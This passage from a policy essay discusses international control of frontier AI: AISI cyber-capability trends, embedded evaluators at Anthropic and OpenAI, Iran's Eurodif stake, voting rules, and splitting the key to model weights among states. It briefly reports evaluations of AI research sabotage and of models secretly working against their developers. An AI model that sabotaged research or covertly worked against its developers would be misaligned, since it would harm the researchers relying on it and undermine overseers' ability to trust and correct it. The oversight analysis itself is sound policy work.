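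AISI can also see patterns across companies. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Capabilities would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though AISI could not say whether they had begun a new one.

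The institute also studies whether models do what their developers intend. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for research sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines research it is supposed to help with, and found no confirmed cases. The result is mildly reassuring, but it cannot rule out sabotage in untested situations.

Testing is cheap compared with training. Ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each would cost at most $25,000 at an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens. Designing a realistic network and interpreting the results are harder, because both need people who understand hacking and AI. Several poorer countries could share a team, as long as companies agreed to give it early access to their models.

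AISI's findings gave Britain no power over Anthropic. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*, the institute doesn't approve or ban models, but developers can use its findings to improve their models' protections. After the April tests, AISI advised organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems. The British government has since used frontier AI in two pilot projects to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in its own systems, NDTV Profit reported. Britain could therefore protect itself better, but it had no say in who else received the model.

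AISI's access is voluntary, as its missed test of Mythos 5.1 showed. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also works through agreements with developers. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time it signed up Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic, so an American company that refused CAISI access would have to consider how the rest of the department might respond.

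### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers normally see a model only when it is nearly finished. In September 2026, Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let a team of independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

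Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But those supervisors work for a public authority that can penalise the bank, while the evaluators work for organisations that the AI company has chosen and can stop inviting.

The evaluators and companies soon disagreed about publication. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and a person familiar with the talks said the company's position had evolved by 8 October.

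On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing what it had to remove.

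Other evaluators get less, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which has a narrower task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has also chosen Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead its work. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should be independent and should not own shares in the company they examine. But Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

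A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls this a pilot. Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable.

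A company can limit an inspection even after admitting the inspectors. Under one of its terms, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that managers skipped a safety test, but OpenAI refuses to confirm this and Apollo cannot establish it independently, Apollo cannot publish the engineer's account. It can only report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

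NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and the staff they can interview. Zvi agrees that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge, but welcomes the assessments because the assessors are credible and the company admitted them voluntarily.

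More access would not solve every problem. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had only six days at OpenAI, over three visits. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to review that they relied heavily on AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement much worse than human researchers'. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to know whether test results mean much outside test conditions.

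Embedded evaluators could help a state such as Chile by publishing facts that its own testers could not obtain, but they would not give Chile a right to those facts. To create that right, an international agency would need to choose and pay some of the evaluators, receive their full reports and share the findings with member states under strict secrecy rules. The supplier state would also have to require companies to admit the evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators part of American-style frontier AI legislation, but its outline of the legislation's five principles gives other governments no role in choosing them.

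### Iran's share in Eurodif

Buying a stake in a project may seem a safer way to gain control of it than asking for inspection rights. Iran tried this in the 1970s with Eurodif, a uranium-enrichment company based in France.

France founded Eurodif in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Sweden withdrew the next year, and in 1975 Iran took over its share through a joint company with France. The joint company owned 25% of Eurodif, and Iran owned 40% of the joint company:

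0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, or 10% of Eurodif

Iran also lent $1 billion towards building the plant and gained the right to buy 10% of its output. It did not get the enrichment technology, which France kept.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cut back the nuclear programme and stopped making payments. It later asked for its loan back and for uranium under the contract, but France refused to deliver any. The two countries settled in 1991, when France agreed to repay about $1.6 billion, including interest. Iran kept its indirect share in Eurodif but never received enriched uranium from the plant.

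Iran was partly responsible, since it had stopped paying, and France had reasons not to supply uranium to a government it distrusted. The other foreign partners did receive fuel, but Iran's experience shows that a minority share gives an owner little protection when the plant is in another country and relations break down. Iran could not run the plant, block French decisions or move its part of the output abroad. Its right to leave was also weak, because recovering the loan took more than a decade.

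The owners of a joint AI project could face the same problem. A 10% shareholder might have a contract for 10% of the computing time, but the host government could still block the shareholder's requests to the data centre. Iranian officials later cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home. A state that paid for an AI project and then lost access might also decide to build its own, if it could afford to.

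### Which votes would count?

An international agency could give states control through votes instead of ownership shares. How much control each state had would depend heavily on how the agency weighted the votes. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China had 15%, so weighting votes by computing power would leave all other states with about 10% of the vote combined.

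If votes followed these shares and decisions needed a two-thirds majority, the United States could pass anything alone with its 75%. China and all the other members would have 25% together, so they could not pass or block anything. Epoch AI's newer estimate gives the same result.

Raising the threshold to 80% would give the smaller members some bargaining power, but only while the United States and China disagreed. On the 2025 figures, the United States would need five more percentage points, which it could get from China or from smaller members that together hold half of the remaining compute. If the United States and China voted together, they would have 90% and would not need any other member's vote.

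Suppose the agency has 150 members with one vote each. A two-thirds majority would be 100 votes, so 100 states with less than 10% of the world's AI compute could outvote both superpowers. Many non-superpower states would like this rule, but the United States would almost certainly refuse to be bound by it. China might support it for general principles, where it has many partners, but would want a veto over inspections of its own companies.

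Under a double majority, a decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members, representing two-thirds of the compute. The EU uses a similar method for many decisions, which need 55% of its member states representing at least 65% of its population.

| Rule | Who can pass a decision? | Who can block it? | Who might accept the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of compute | The United States alone | The United States | The United States |
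| Two-thirds of states | Any 100 of the 150 members | Any 51 members | Most non-superpower states; China for non-binding decisions |
| Double majority | The United States with at least 99 others | The United States, or any 51 members | Many non-superpower states; possibly the United States |

A double majority would protect China least. China has only 15% of the compute and one of the 150 votes, so it couldn't block a decision without many allies. It would probably join only if major decisions also needed its consent. The other members could then still prevent the superpowers from using the agency as they liked, but either superpower could block any attempt by the agency to restrain it.

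Members would also have to decide what happens when a vote fails. If a company needed a double majority to release a model, the United States alone could block the release, as could any 51 members. If members needed a double majority to withdraw a service, the United States would have to persuade 99 other states before cutting off foreign users. Non-superpower states that mainly want reliable access should therefore ask for a vote on withdrawal, while those that mainly fear dangerous models should ask for one on release.

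The United States is more likely to accept the vote on release, because it would keep its veto. The vote on withdrawal would have prevented the June order if the United States had obeyed the result. Intelsat's large shareholder also needed partners to make important decisions, but its members were sharing satellites rather than deciding whether the United States could act on a security fear.

### Sharing the keys

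Technical measures could enforce some decisions, and states would not have to rely entirely on a government's promise. A developer could encrypt a copy of a model's weights and divide the key among several states, so that nobody could run the copy unless enough of those states supplied their parts.

A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 makes this possible. Suppose the secret key is 7, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The developer draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as:

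y = 7 + 3x

Each custodian gets one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two custodians can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One custodian cannot, because many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key.

The number of custodians who must agree determines what kind of control they have. If there are *n* custodians and *k* must agree to use the model, then:

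refusals needed to block its use = n − k + 1

Suppose the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Brazil each hold a share of the key. If all five must agree, Kenya can veto a dangerous use, but the United States can also stop the service alone. If only three must agree, neither country can block the others by itself. The same key therefore cannot give a state both a veto and protection from other states' vetoes.

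Custodians could use different rules for different decisions, for example by requiring all five to approve changes to the model but only three to keep an approved version running. This would be harder to enforce, because the software that applied the rules would also need protection.

The arrangement has other limits. Chips have to decrypt the weights to answer a request, even if only inside protected hardware, and someone who controls the building might find a way to copy them. The host government could also seize the machines or cut off their electricity. If the machines were switched off, a thief might get only encrypted files, but the service would still stop. Keeping copies in two or three countries would reduce the risk of losing the service but make theft easier.

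Shared custody also covers only the copies inside the system. If Anthropic kept its original weights, it could still use and change the model without asking the custodians. To control the original, the custodians would need a lock on Anthropic's own computers, which the company and the supplier state would probably both resist.

The shared copy would also soon be out of date. Custodians who received Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have been two versions behind by September. Like a neutral reserve, they would depend on the developer and its government for every new version.

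### Who would speak for poorer states?

Even a rule of one state, one vote would leave many poor countries with little influence. An agency with 150 members needs a smaller board for urgent decisions, and most countries would not have a permanent seat. At the International Monetary Fund, more than 40 sub-Saharan African countries shared two of the 24 seats on the Executive Board until the Fund added a third African seat in 2024.

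A regional seat lets a small country take part without sending its own expert to every meeting, but the country's interests may differ from those of the seat holder. Suppose Nigeria represents a group that includes Niger and Togo. Nigeria may want to attract an American data centre, while Niger and Togo mainly want cheap access and models that work in their languages. The group could rotate the seat, publish how its representative votes and require a discussion before important decisions.

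Poor countries would also need their own technical advice. A minister's right to be informed is of little use if a 200-page test report arrives the day before a vote. The agency could pay for a team of specialists chosen by its poorer members. Funding the team from a fixed share of the agency's budget would protect it better than relying on voluntary donations, which a rich member could stop after a vote it disliked.

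Governments could also misuse greater control. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates were among the Call's first supporters, and voters cannot easily remove the government in any of them. Such a government might use locally held weights to monitor its opponents, or use a veto over releases to demand political censorship. Detailed test results could help its intelligence services break into other countries' systems.

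Democratic governments can misuse this power too. Gupta recounts that the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company tried to stop it from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued and won a preliminary order from one court, but another refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. Gupta notes that a foreign military customer in a dispute with an AI company or its government would have none of this legal protection.

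The director of Britain's AISI wrote publicly to a parliamentary committee about the missed Mythos 5.1 test, so lawmakers could question the government about it. An international agency would have no parliament to hold it to account, and international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. A company the agency wrongly blocked, or a citizen harmed by its decision, might have nowhere to complain. The founding treaty could require written reasons for each decision and create an independent tribunal to review them.

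The agency could also give some rights more widely than others. Every member could vote and receive general safety warnings, while only governments with independent courts and strict security could hold model weights or see instructions for carrying out cyberattacks. This would reduce the risk of misuse, but it would deny those restricted rights to some of the states with the least access today. Those states could object that the United States keeps its own frontier models however it uses them.
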